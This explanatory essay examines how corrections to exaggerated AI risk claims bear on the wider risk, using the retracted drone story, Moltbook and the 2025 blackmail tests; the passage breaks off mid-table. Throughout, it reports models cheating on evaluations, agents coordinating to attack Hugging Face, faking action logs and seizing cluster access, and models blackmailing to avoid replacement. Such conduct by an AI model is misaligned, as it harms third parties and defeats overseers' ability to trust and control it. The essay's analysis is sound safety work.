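# When an AI risk claim turns out to be exaggerated: what follows for the wider risk

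## What a correction can and cannot show: the drone that never attacked its operator

People who warn about artificial intelligence usually make *specific claims*, which are statements about a particular incident, experiment, number or date offered as a sign of danger from AI. Each claim illustrates or supports a *wider risk*, the general possibility of harm. Some specific claims turn out to be false, and others describe something real but much smaller than first reported. Part of the audience then concludes that the wider risk was imaginary too. That inference is sometimes good and often bad, depending on how much the specific claim had contributed to the argument for the wider risk.

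A *pathway*, a step-by-step causal route from an AI system to a harm, lies between the two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that most discussion of human extinction from AI centers on two pathways. One involves accidents and misuse, as when a malicious group uses an AI system to design a pathogen. The other, which gets more attention in the literature, involves AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human interests and resist human correction. In early summer 2023, many readers briefly believed that the US Air Force had seen a small version of this resistance in a simulator.

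### The story and its withdrawal

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. According to Robinson and Bridgewater's write-up for the Society, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, he described a simulated mission in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final go or no-go. The drone earned points for destroying sites and lost points whenever the operator said no, so it killed the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton drew the mild conclusion that nobody should discuss AI and autonomy without discussing ethics.

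The write-up went viral. Vice ran the story as an account of a real simulated test, and the log of changes at the foot of its article shows how quickly it was corrected. On the evening of 1 June the editors put quotation marks around "kills" to make clear that nobody had died. Shortly before one in the morning on 2 June they added the Air Force's denial, and at half past seven they added a statement from the Society that Hamilton had misspoken. These corrections did not reach everybody. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, examined an Instagram video posted that day whose maker still presented the drone as real.

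Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, denied in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) that the department had run any such simulation. Hamilton told the Society that he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and did not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

These two explanations do not quite fit together. Stefanek said that people had taken the colonel's remarks out of context and that he had meant them as anecdote. But Robinson and Bridgewater recorded him as saying "We were training it in simulation", which reports an event, and no context makes it hypothetical. Hamilton's own explanation, that he misspoke, fits the words better. Outsiders could not check the denial either. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could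 not verify what simulations the Air Force or its partners might have run, or find out where the thought experiment came from. It did establish that the one witness had withdrawn his account. No log, recording or second witness has emerged, so there is no reason left to believe that the simulation happened.

### Four things that travelled together

The drone story packed four separate things into one anecdote, and most of the confusion afterwards came from treating them as one.

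The claim that the US Air Force ran a simulation in which a drone killed its operator is false, as far as anyone can tell.

The only evidence for the claim was a talk by Hamilton. Dozens of posts and articles repeated it, but they all relied on one conference report of that talk, so they added no evidence, and none was left when he withdrew his account. The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reports that the defence and AI experts its reporter spoke to while the original version was still spreading were all very sceptical. There was also a technical reason for doubt, because a simulated drone can learn to bomb a control tower only if the programmers have put a tower into the simulation, made it destructible, and arranged for the operator's vetoes to stop when it falls.

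The anecdote was memorable for its pathway, a sequence of steps that does not depend on Hamilton or the Air Force. Designers reward a system for something that differs from what they want. In the anecdote, they reward it for destroying missile sites but want it to do so only when a human agrees. The system finds that human refusals lower its score, so it takes an available action that stops them. When the designers forbid that action, it finds another.

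Journalists immediately connected the drone story to the wider risk that AI systems might escape human control, with consequences up to extinction. Vice's article went from the drone to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips, and Defense One's ended with the open letter from that spring in which industry leaders had warned of extinction.

Even if the drone story had been true, it would have supported only part of the argument that people will lose control of AI. Swoboda and colleagues lay out that argument in five steps. People find it hard to specify what they want from a system. The system adopts intermediate goals, such as staying switched on or gathering resources, because these serve almost any final goal. Its abilities come to exceed human ones, perhaps quickly, as it improves itself. It resists when people try to shut it down or change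 its goals. And it wins, because by then it is far more capable than they are. Hamilton's drone illustrated the bad specification, the intermediate goal and the resistance, but not the growth in ability or the victory. Each of those two is a *necessary premise*, meaning that the argument doesn't reach its conclusion without it. Getting from "a drone did this in a simulator" to "AI will probably kill everyone" therefore requires premises that the drone story never supported.

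### Losing a reason and gaining a contrary one

A correction can invite the mistake that logicians call *denying the antecedent*, which has the form: if P, then Q; not P; therefore not Q. In the drone case, the argument would be that if the simulation took place, then an AI system that works for points can turn on its supervisor; the simulation did not take place; therefore no such system can. This reasoning fails because Q may be true for some other reason. Rain makes the pavement wet, but the pavement can also be wet on a dry day because street cleaners have just gone past.

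The *argument from fallacy* is the mistake of deciding that a conclusion is false because someone argued badly for it. People often argue badly for true things. Hardly anyone states either mistake in full; they say "so it was all hype" and leave the audience to fill in the missing step.

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock provides better terms for what a correction does. Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, meaning that it can be good and still give way to new information, which he calls a defeater. He distinguishes two kinds. Suppose a person has seen many swans, all white, and believes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells him that some are not. This is a *rebutting* defeater because it gives him a reason to think the belief is false. Then Simon, whom he trusts, tells him that Herbert is incompetent. This is an *undercutting* defeater because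 it removes the reason that Herbert's testimony had given, without providing any evidence about swans. Herbert may be incompetent and still be right by accident, since Australia does have black swans.

The drone affair produced both kinds of defeater. Stefanek's denial rebuts the specific claim, since it is a direct reason to think that no simulation took place. Hamilton's retraction undercuts his own testimony. Neither statement rebuts the wider risk, because neither speaker gave any reason to think that systems trained to score points won't act against their supervisors, and Hamilton explicitly said that they plausibly could. In Pollock's strict sense, an undercutting defeater attacks the inference from a premise, whereas the Air Force's correction removed the premise itself. Either way, the correction removes one reason to believe in the wider risk without giving a reason to doubt it.

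According to Pollock, a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. Whether the wider risk claim survives the drone correction therefore depends on the other arguments for it. Defeat can also be partial, since the philosopher Matthew McGrath counts any reduction in the support that a justification provides as defeat. Many corrections of AI stories are partial in this way. They find that an experiment happened but showed less than reported, or that a number had a real basis but was too high.

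### The arithmetic of a withdrawn story

Degrees of support call for probabilities, and the simplest tool is Bayes' rule in its odds form. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1:4. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives it, is then a single multiplication:

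odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader in May 2023 gives odds of 1:4 to the hypothesis that AI systems trained for points will work around the people who supervise them. (The figures are invented; only their relations matter.) She reads about the drone and judges that she is three times as likely to hear such a story if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. She multiplies her odds by 3 to get 3:4, a probability of about 43%. The next morning Hamilton withdraws the story. She now has to divide by the same 3, which returns her odds to 1:4, or 20%. She has no reason to go lower, because her original odds did not depend on the drone story.

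She has no reason to stay at 43% either, but some people seem to have done just that. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, complained in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) that the retraction made no difference to people who already distrusted the military. They said it could have happened. Perhaps it could, but anyone who became more alarmed because of the story and stayed that way after the retraction was still counting the retracted story as evidence.

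*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the same numbers in a medical example, which can be extended to show the exception. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4. Suppose the laboratory then reports a mistake. If it mixed up the samples, the result is void and the odds return to 1:4. If it misread a negative result as positive, the correction is evidence that the patient is healthy. Only 10% of the sick test negative, against 70% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is one seventh and the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:28, a probability of about 3%.

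The Air Force corrected the drone story by reporting that nobody had run the simulation. This removed the story as evidence of the risk but added no evidence against it. If the Air Force had run the simulation many times and the drone had accepted every veto, that negative result would have been a real reason for calm.

Still, the absence of an event can be evidence. This follows from a short theorem listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia: the probability of a hypothesis is a weighted average of its probability if some event happens and its probability if the event does not. So if the event would raise the probability, its absence must lower it. How much lower depends on how likely the hypothesis made the event. Sickness made a positive test 90% likely, so a negative test counted heavily against sickness. The hypothesis about AI systems and their supervisors made no comparable prediction about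 what the US Air Force would simulate and announce by the spring of 2023. Suppose the chance of such an announcement was 3% if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a true announcement is again 3, but the ratio for no announcement is 97 to 99, which lowers the reader's probability only from 20% to 19.7%.

A missing event counts against a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis predicted it. A forecaster who names a year for a catastrophe takes a much greater risk of being wrong than someone who only finds an anecdote illustrative, and should lose more credibility when nothing happens.

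The calculation also assumes that the retraction gives no other evidence about the risk. Someone who had heard many warnings from the same source might reasonably trust it less afterwards, though that judgment has to rest on the source's whole record. Returning to odds of 1:4 is also only as justified as the reasons for those odds. Someone who worried only because of the drone story should return to the odds he gave before hearing it, which may have been close to zero.

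### Reward hacking without the drone

*Independent support* for a risk is evidence that does not depend on the specific claim being true. By 2023 there was plenty of it for the early steps of the drone's pathway, from cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the measure its developers train or test it on without doing what they wanted the measure to capture. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that his favourite example was a Tetris bot that stacked the blocks poorly but learned to pause the game just before the last one fell, so that it never lost. OpenAI described a similar case in 2016, in which an agent (a system that takes actions over many steps) played a boat-racing game by circling and hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the course.

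These are old results from small game-playing programs. Scharre used his example to argue that such systems usually surprise people by taking instructions literally or exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and rarely because they have understood their situation and turned on the person in charge. On that reading, the drone story got the mechanism roughly right but misrepresented it as rebellion.

The evidence from 2026 concerns far more capable systems. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried in June to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a figure, because the model cheated too much. METR's yardstick is the 50% time horizon. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains it, the testers set over a hundred coding tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a day, and work out the length of task that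 the model completes half the time. By cheating METR means that the model exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses strategies that the task forbids, in place of solving the problem. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same standard set-up. The estimate of the model's ability then depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

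| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, so the figure of 270 hours seems to reflect little real ability. This is a clear case of reward hacking. The model would get more than twenty times as much credit for passing the tests by any means as it gets for doing the work.

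There are reasons to be careful with this evidence. METR thinks its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions for them, but also that the exercise was not formal oversight. Still, OpenAI is unlikely to have used a veto to make its own model look more dishonest, so the approval requirement is a poor reason to doubt the cheating.

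METR's findings give good support for the early steps of the drone scenario and much weaker support for the last one. Capable systems do find ways to score well without serving the purpose of the task, and they will use them even when the rules forbid it. But cheating on a coding test is a long way from disabling a supervisor. Some of the behaviour METR reports is closer to that: the model concealed misbehaviour, and the incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence of it. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face a month later went further still. However, METR was testing the model's capabilities rather than its aims, and its conclusion was partly reassuring. The bad behaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring caught it, which METR took as a sign that worse tendencies would have been discovered too.

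It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because such a model might have learned to evade detection. The rule about missing events applies here too. A clean record is evidence against a model being dangerous only if a dangerous model would probably have shown faults.

All this establishes very little about weapons. METR's tasks were software tasks with no target and no operator, and a model stealing the answers to a programming test is not evidence of how a targeting system would respond to a veto. The sceptics in the drone affair had arguments about weapons that did not depend on the retraction. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, told the BBC that designers of aircraft control systems always include a second computer, programmed by older methods, that can shut the first one down if it behaves strangely. If that holds for an armed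 drone, and if the first computer cannot disable the second, the pathway fails at the step where the system gets rid of the veto. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons under its Directive 3000.09 would have caught anything of the kind before it reached the field. Both men know the engineering practice and procedure they describe, and their claims give real grounds for thinking Hamilton's scenario less likely in an aircraft than in a game, but they are not test results. The Air Force had no test results either way, since by Hamilton's account it had never tested a weaponised AI like this, in the air or in a simulator.

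## Moltbook: faked AI conspiracies, then real coordination between agents

Moltbook was a real website with real AI agents on it, whereas the event in the drone story never happened. The dispute was about who had written Moltbook's most alarming posts. The site opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where only agents could post and people could watch. The agents ran on a framework called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to write something. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) puts the number of agents that registered in the first three days at more than 150,000.

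The agents appeared to debate their own consciousness, found a religion called Crustafarianism, publish manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, and work on a language that people could not follow. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress runs away from human control. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the most incredible thing of its kind he had seen recently, and pointed to the agents' discussions of how to speak privately. The headline on the Associated Press story in Fortune described agents plotting to overthrow humans, although Huamani (2026) noted in the opening lines of *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some people seemed to be role-playing as AI.

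The specific claim was that agents left to themselves had begun to conspire against people. The wider risk is that agents will work together against their operators' instructions.

There was a similar scare in 2017, when newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots for inventing their own language. Facebook's researchers had trained the bots to bargain with each other without rewarding them for using ordinary English, so the bots drifted into a repetitive shorthand. The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could bargain with people. Dhruv Batra, who worked on that experiment, said in Fortune (2026) that the training data of Moltbook's agents no doubt included the press coverage of it: "we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo." The same data included science fiction about robots and many Reddit threads in which people ask to continue in private.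 A language model trained on this material can write about secret channels without planning to use one.

### Who wrote the posts

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how its researchers looked at the site within days of its launch, browsing like ordinary visitors, and found that anyone could read and alter the whole database. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the database listed about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents for each. One person could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and people could post as agents, because the site had no way to tell an AI from a human with a script.

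The widely repeated figure of 17,000 matters less than the missing check, because eighty-eight agents with one owner might still conspire. The posts were not evidence of a conspiracy because a marketer, a prankster or an agent imitating science fiction could have produced any of them, whether or not agents have any tendency to conspire. Readers who had grown more worried because of the posts should therefore have returned to their earlier view, as with the withdrawn drone story.

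Some of the fakes were easy to catch. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Stewart had no obvious motive to play the story down, since his institute has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction.

Li, who works at Tsinghua University, used the timing of posts to try to determine, across the whole platform, whether agents were acting autonomously or on human prompts. An agent that wakes every four hours posts at fairly even intervals, but a person who tells it to post immediately makes those intervals less regular. For each author with enough posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and a result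 above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Li then identified the first author to post on each of six viral themes. As a second test, Li compared how common each theme was before and after a shutdown of about 44 hours at the start of February.

| Theme | Timing of the first author's posts | Fall in the theme's share after the restart | Li's verdict on 12 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold | human origin |
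| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9-fold | human origin |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | irregular | 2.5-fold | human origin |
| Manifestos against humans | mixed | 7.2-fold | human origin |
| Talk of "my human" | could not classify | 3.9-fold | suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | could not classify | 1.6-fold | mixed |

In the first version of the paper, dated 7 February, Li reported that three of the six themes showed signs of human intervention, one was mixed and two could not be classified. Five days later, Li (2026) revised the paper to cover more than twice as many posts and used the falls after the restart to raise the number of themes with signs of human intervention to four. None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous agent in either version.

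Li's analysis is good, but it is weakest on the two themes that frightened people most, the manifestos and the secret languages. The first account to post a manifesto scored 0.88, which is in the ambiguous middle range. Li attributed the manifestos to humans because they almost vanished after the restart, when owners had to reconnect their agents. But all six themes became rarer, and Li attributes the fall in "my human" talk to an interruption in the site's suggested topics. The manifestos would also have declined if they were a fad that had run its course. The origin of the secret languages remains unresolved.

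Li's supporting checks also gave weaker results in the revised version. In the first version, agents with irregular timing more often belonged to throwaway Twitter accounts and posted more promotional material. Neither link held in the revision's larger dataset, so the restart is now the main evidence that irregular timing indicates human involvement. The revised paper gives contradictory accounts of the restart. It states in one place that human-run agents came back first because every agent needed reconnecting, and in another that scheduled agents came back first because they didn't need reconnecting.

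Nobody has found a viral conspiracy on Moltbook that an agent demonstrably started on its own, though Li's result doesn't show that people wrote them all. Because anyone could easily post as an agent, this lack of evidence is enough reason to withdraw the specific claim. The manifestos were also rare, making up 0.43% of posts even before the shutdown.

Most exchanges between the agents were dull. An earlier analysis that Li cites found that over 93% of comments received no reply and that about a third of all messages were copies of viral templates. Li found that agents returned one another's comments about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in a typical human network. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that the agents barely adapted to each other and that no lasting leaders or shared points of reference formed. The clearest coordination in Li's data came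 from four accounts that produced 32% of the comments Li had collected by early February, nearly all of them on a single day and often within seconds of each other. Li attributes this to human operators running scripts. However, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists two papers that reported coordinated swarms and the theft of access keys.

### The faults that were real

The same investigators found security flaws in Moltbook that were unrelated to the claims about consciousness or revolution. The site's founder said an AI had written all of its code. Wiz found 1.5 million exposed login tokens, along with 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations, some of which contained working credentials for other companies' services. A stranger could have taken over any account on the site. They could also have rewritten any post, which Wiz confirmed by rewriting one. The maintainer fixed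 the flaws within hours of hearing about them.

Wiz considered the ability to rewrite posts more dangerous than the leak. Thousands of agents were reading those posts, and an agent may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads (prompt injection). A later security analysis, covered in The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents*, also concluded that the network was a gateway for malicious commands, and that it was smaller and less autonomous than advertised. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* adds that, in some early research, agents that interacted repeatedly settled on shared conventions without being told to, and a small committed minority could then overturn them, suggesting that the weak point is how an agent decides whom to believe.

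The people who debunked the conspiracies also described a more plausible pathway to harm, in which agents act on messages from unvetted senders. This doesn't require any hostility to humans.

### July 2026

Five months later, agents did coordinate against instructions, on a large scale and with consequences outside the company that ran them. The main accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

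OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure agents' hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work without contact with one another or the internet. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not open the target. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these left a request for help where other agents could read it. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had used this unsanctioned message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which they ran commands on its servers and obtained some private data.

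Agents on the board worked together, unlike those on Moltbook, whose comments went unanswered. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of them. Agents developed rules for who could change shared files and who could veto a plan, though they sometimes broke them. Some posted angry complaints about peers who had ruined their work. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. Once the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part.

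The agents were trying to pass a test. Within hours they worked out how to produce the required data without breaking into anything. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the data. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. This is reward hacking by hundreds of agents at once. The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check and the agents could have passed by handing in the data on the first night.

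### Two inferences that fail

Wiz and Stewart showed that the Moltbook posts were poor evidence that agents coordinate against instructions, but they did not rebut the wider risk. If a person prompted an agent to write a manifesto, the agent was following instructions, so the manifesto is not evidence of what agents do when they have a reason to disobey. Someone who concluded in February that agents do not coordinate against instructions, because the Moltbook conspiracies were fake, would have been reasoning badly even before the events of July proved them wrong.

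He could have made a better argument by pointing out that the agents running on their own mostly ignored each other. But this was weak evidence about what agents would do in the conditions of July. Moltbook's agents had no problem in common, so even agents with a tendency to coordinate had little opportunity to show it. They ran every few hours, commented on the newest posts and stopped. In July, many of the agents were stuck on the same kind of impossible task, some ran for days, and each could build on what the last had found. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that came up on the board belonged to a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

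The opposite inference, that July vindicated the Moltbook posts, is mistaken if it means the posts were genuine after all. What OpenAI's agents did in July is not evidence of who typed a manifesto on 30 January.

The events of July strengthened the case of people who had other reasons to worry in January and had used Moltbook only as an illustration. Anyone whose worry rested on the screenshots was right by luck, and the debunkers were still right about the posts. The July messages also looked little like the screenshots. They contained no declarations against humanity, and although their clipped English shorthand was hard for outsiders to follow, they consisted of names, questions, offers and replies about a scorer. The winter warning that came closest to describing July was about agents that trust unvetted messages. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that its task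 did not cover attacking a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as permission and carried on.

The July case is independent evidence of the wider risk, and much better evidence than Moltbook, because investigators could establish who had written what. Nobody could have done that for the screenshots in January. Wijk and colleagues tried to match 100 randomly chosen messages to the records of the agents that sent them. From this, they estimate that the agents whose records they held accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

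### Motive and severity

For the August reports, investigators read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes out while it works. They found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway because it would help the others on the board. OpenAI also quotes agents that read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to join, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. These findings contradict the explanation Fortune (2026) ran at the end of July, that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who had helped to write the company's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which can still be true.

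The two reports also differ over what the agents wanted. OpenAI names looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, whereas Wijk and colleagues put learning about the scorer first. Both are forms of cheating on a test, so the difference matters little in judging whether the agents were malicious, but it matters more for prevention. Tighter restrictions on access to the solutions would not have stopped agents that already had the answer and wanted to know how it would be checked.

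Many agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contain entries that agents had successfully faked, all of them small tests. In a short summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were nearly always trying to get past the scorer. That is moderately reassuring, but a tool for faking records works on a human reader as well as on a scorer. The finding about motives is also limited by how the records were read. Some 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, were too much for the investigators to read themselves, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to spell out that an agent had submitted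 malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have made the agents look more honest, more impressive and better organised than they were.

Severity is just as hard to judge. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran without the protections used in the company's public products. When OpenAI tested those protections, it found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could cut the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that holds up, customers would be much less likely to encounter this behaviour than the story alone suggests. However, the figure is OpenAI's own, from a test it designed after the event.

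However, after Hugging Face had shut them out, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs of trouble in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several more. No one at OpenAI stopped the attack at its height. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why, and cannot tell how far the attack would have gone otherwise.

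OpenAI set limits on the outside inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The agreed questions did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether what happened in July was part of a broader pattern. There is some evidence of a pattern, since The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The inquiry also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI says it had trained some agents to work in teams, and that the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. This fits its monitoring of an earlier training run, in which unauthorised messages became more common as training went on, but so far OpenAI is the only source for the explanation.

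## The blackmail experiments: a real result read as more than it showed

Nobody could be sure that an AI had written the alarming posts on Moltbook, but language models clearly wrote the threats in the blackmail experiments of 2025. Researchers read the transcripts, and models from several companies did much the same thing. However, the people they threatened and those people's employers were fictional. The tests could not support the broad claim that spread, that AI models will blackmail people to stay switched on, although a narrower claim survives all the criticism that followed.

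### A company with no other way out

Anthropic described the original test in May 2025 in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4, the safety report that accompanied the model. Testers had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

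The testers varied what the emails said about the system that would replace Opus 4. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails said that its successor shared its values and was more capable, and more often when they implied that the successor did not share its values. Newspapers repeated the 84% figure, which comes from the milder version of the test.

Opus 4 had a strong preference for gentler methods, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. To get blackmail, the testers designed the scenario so that the model could only threaten the engineer or accept its replacement. In the same document Anthropic calls extreme actions of this kind rare and difficult to elicit. That sounds like a contradiction of the 84%, but the two statements answer different questions:

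rate of such blackmail in use = share of deployments that resemble the test × rate of blackmail in those deployments

The test estimated only the last term. If one deployment in a million looked like the invented company (a made-up figure), a blackmail rate of 84% would mean less than one case per million deployments. Even that estimate assumes that real situations would offer as few alternatives as the scenario did.

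A follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers, according to VentureBeat. The models were placed in simulated companies, where they could read email and act on their own. Besides blackmail, some models leaked defence blueprints, and in extreme scenarios some took actions that could have led to a person's death. The highest blackmail rate was 96%, a figure Anthropic later gave for Opus 4.

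In a passage that Fortune (2025) quoted, the researchers argued that consistency across developers pointed to a fundamental risk from agents rather than a quirk of one company's methods. This is stronger evidence than the system card provided, because it makes a mistake specific to Anthropic an unlikely explanation. But the results from the sixteen models are not independent, since developers train them on much of the same internet text and the researchers tested them in the same kind of artificial scenario. If the scenario was misleading, testing more models in it could not reveal that.

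### Pushed into corners

Some of the coverage was careful. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), refers to an ability that the test did demonstrate. Fortune (2025) generalized about the model's behavior, writing that it often resorts to blackmail when threatened with replacement, but the next sentence made clear that the scenario was fictional.

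VentureBeat went further, writing that the systems "didn't just malfunction when pushed into corners" but deliberately chose to do harm. The researchers had designed the experiment to push the models into corners. They wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives, such as raising the problem with a user.

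The Decoder wrote that Opus 4 sometimes began "showing a mind of its own" under simulated threats, for example when it believed it had escaped to an outside server. In the example Anthropic published of such a scenario, the instructions told the model that it had escaped and ordered it to continue setting itself up. Anthropic explained that the model deferred too much to its instructions, which is nearly the opposite of having a mind of its own. That deference is still a fault, and it is a security problem if someone malicious writes the instructions.

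Some of the language of motive in the news coverage came from the researchers, who had described the models as willing to take harmful actions intentionally "in pursuit of their goals". The testers had supplied the situation, most of the pressure and, in some versions, the goal itself, but a reader could easily conclude from this wording that the models already had goals of their own.

### What a chimpanzee named Nim has to do with it

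The most thorough criticism came from inside the field. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, examined research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers do not want. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

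Those attempts seemed to succeed at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised their animals almost as children collected such moments without asking how often a striking combination would turn up by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. The funding disappeared after he published.

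Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in the scheming literature: reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and interpretations that go beyond the results. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

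Critics of the blackmail test object that the researchers closed off the alternatives, applied strong pressure and shaped the story in other ways that encouraged the result, as the researchers acknowledge in the study's supplementary material. The critics ask whether a menacing cover story makes an ordinary finding look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver between the two, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. A 2025 dispute over models that seemed to resist shutdown concerned the same issue. Contradictory instructions may well explain part of that behavior, but some models overrode the shutdown command even after explicit instructions not to.

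The critics also object to words such as "willing" and "pretending". They argue that a language model can take on many roles, and that playing a role convincingly does not reveal a desire to act that way, any more than it does for an actor who plays a gangster.

The comparison with apes only partly fits the blackmail case. "Water bird" is evidence of language only if an observer interprets it generously, but a threat to expose an affair does the same harm to the person who receives it whether the sender has intentions or is completing a familiar plot. Summerfield and colleagues concede that chimpanzees, unlike AI models, were not getting rapidly more capable every few months. They say they do not mean to dismiss scheming or existential risk, and want better methods because they take both seriously.

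Their most useful distinction is between capability, the ability to perform an act, and propensity, the tendency to attempt it. If we apply this distinction to the blackmail tests and divide propensity further, the criticisms apply more strongly to some of these categories than to others.

| Claim about the models | Support from the 2025 tests | Criticism that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| They can produce blackmail | Strong, across several developers | None removes it |
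| They tend to choose it when other options exist | Little, since Opus 4 preferred to plead | The forced choice, the pressure, and the shaping of scenarios to get a result |
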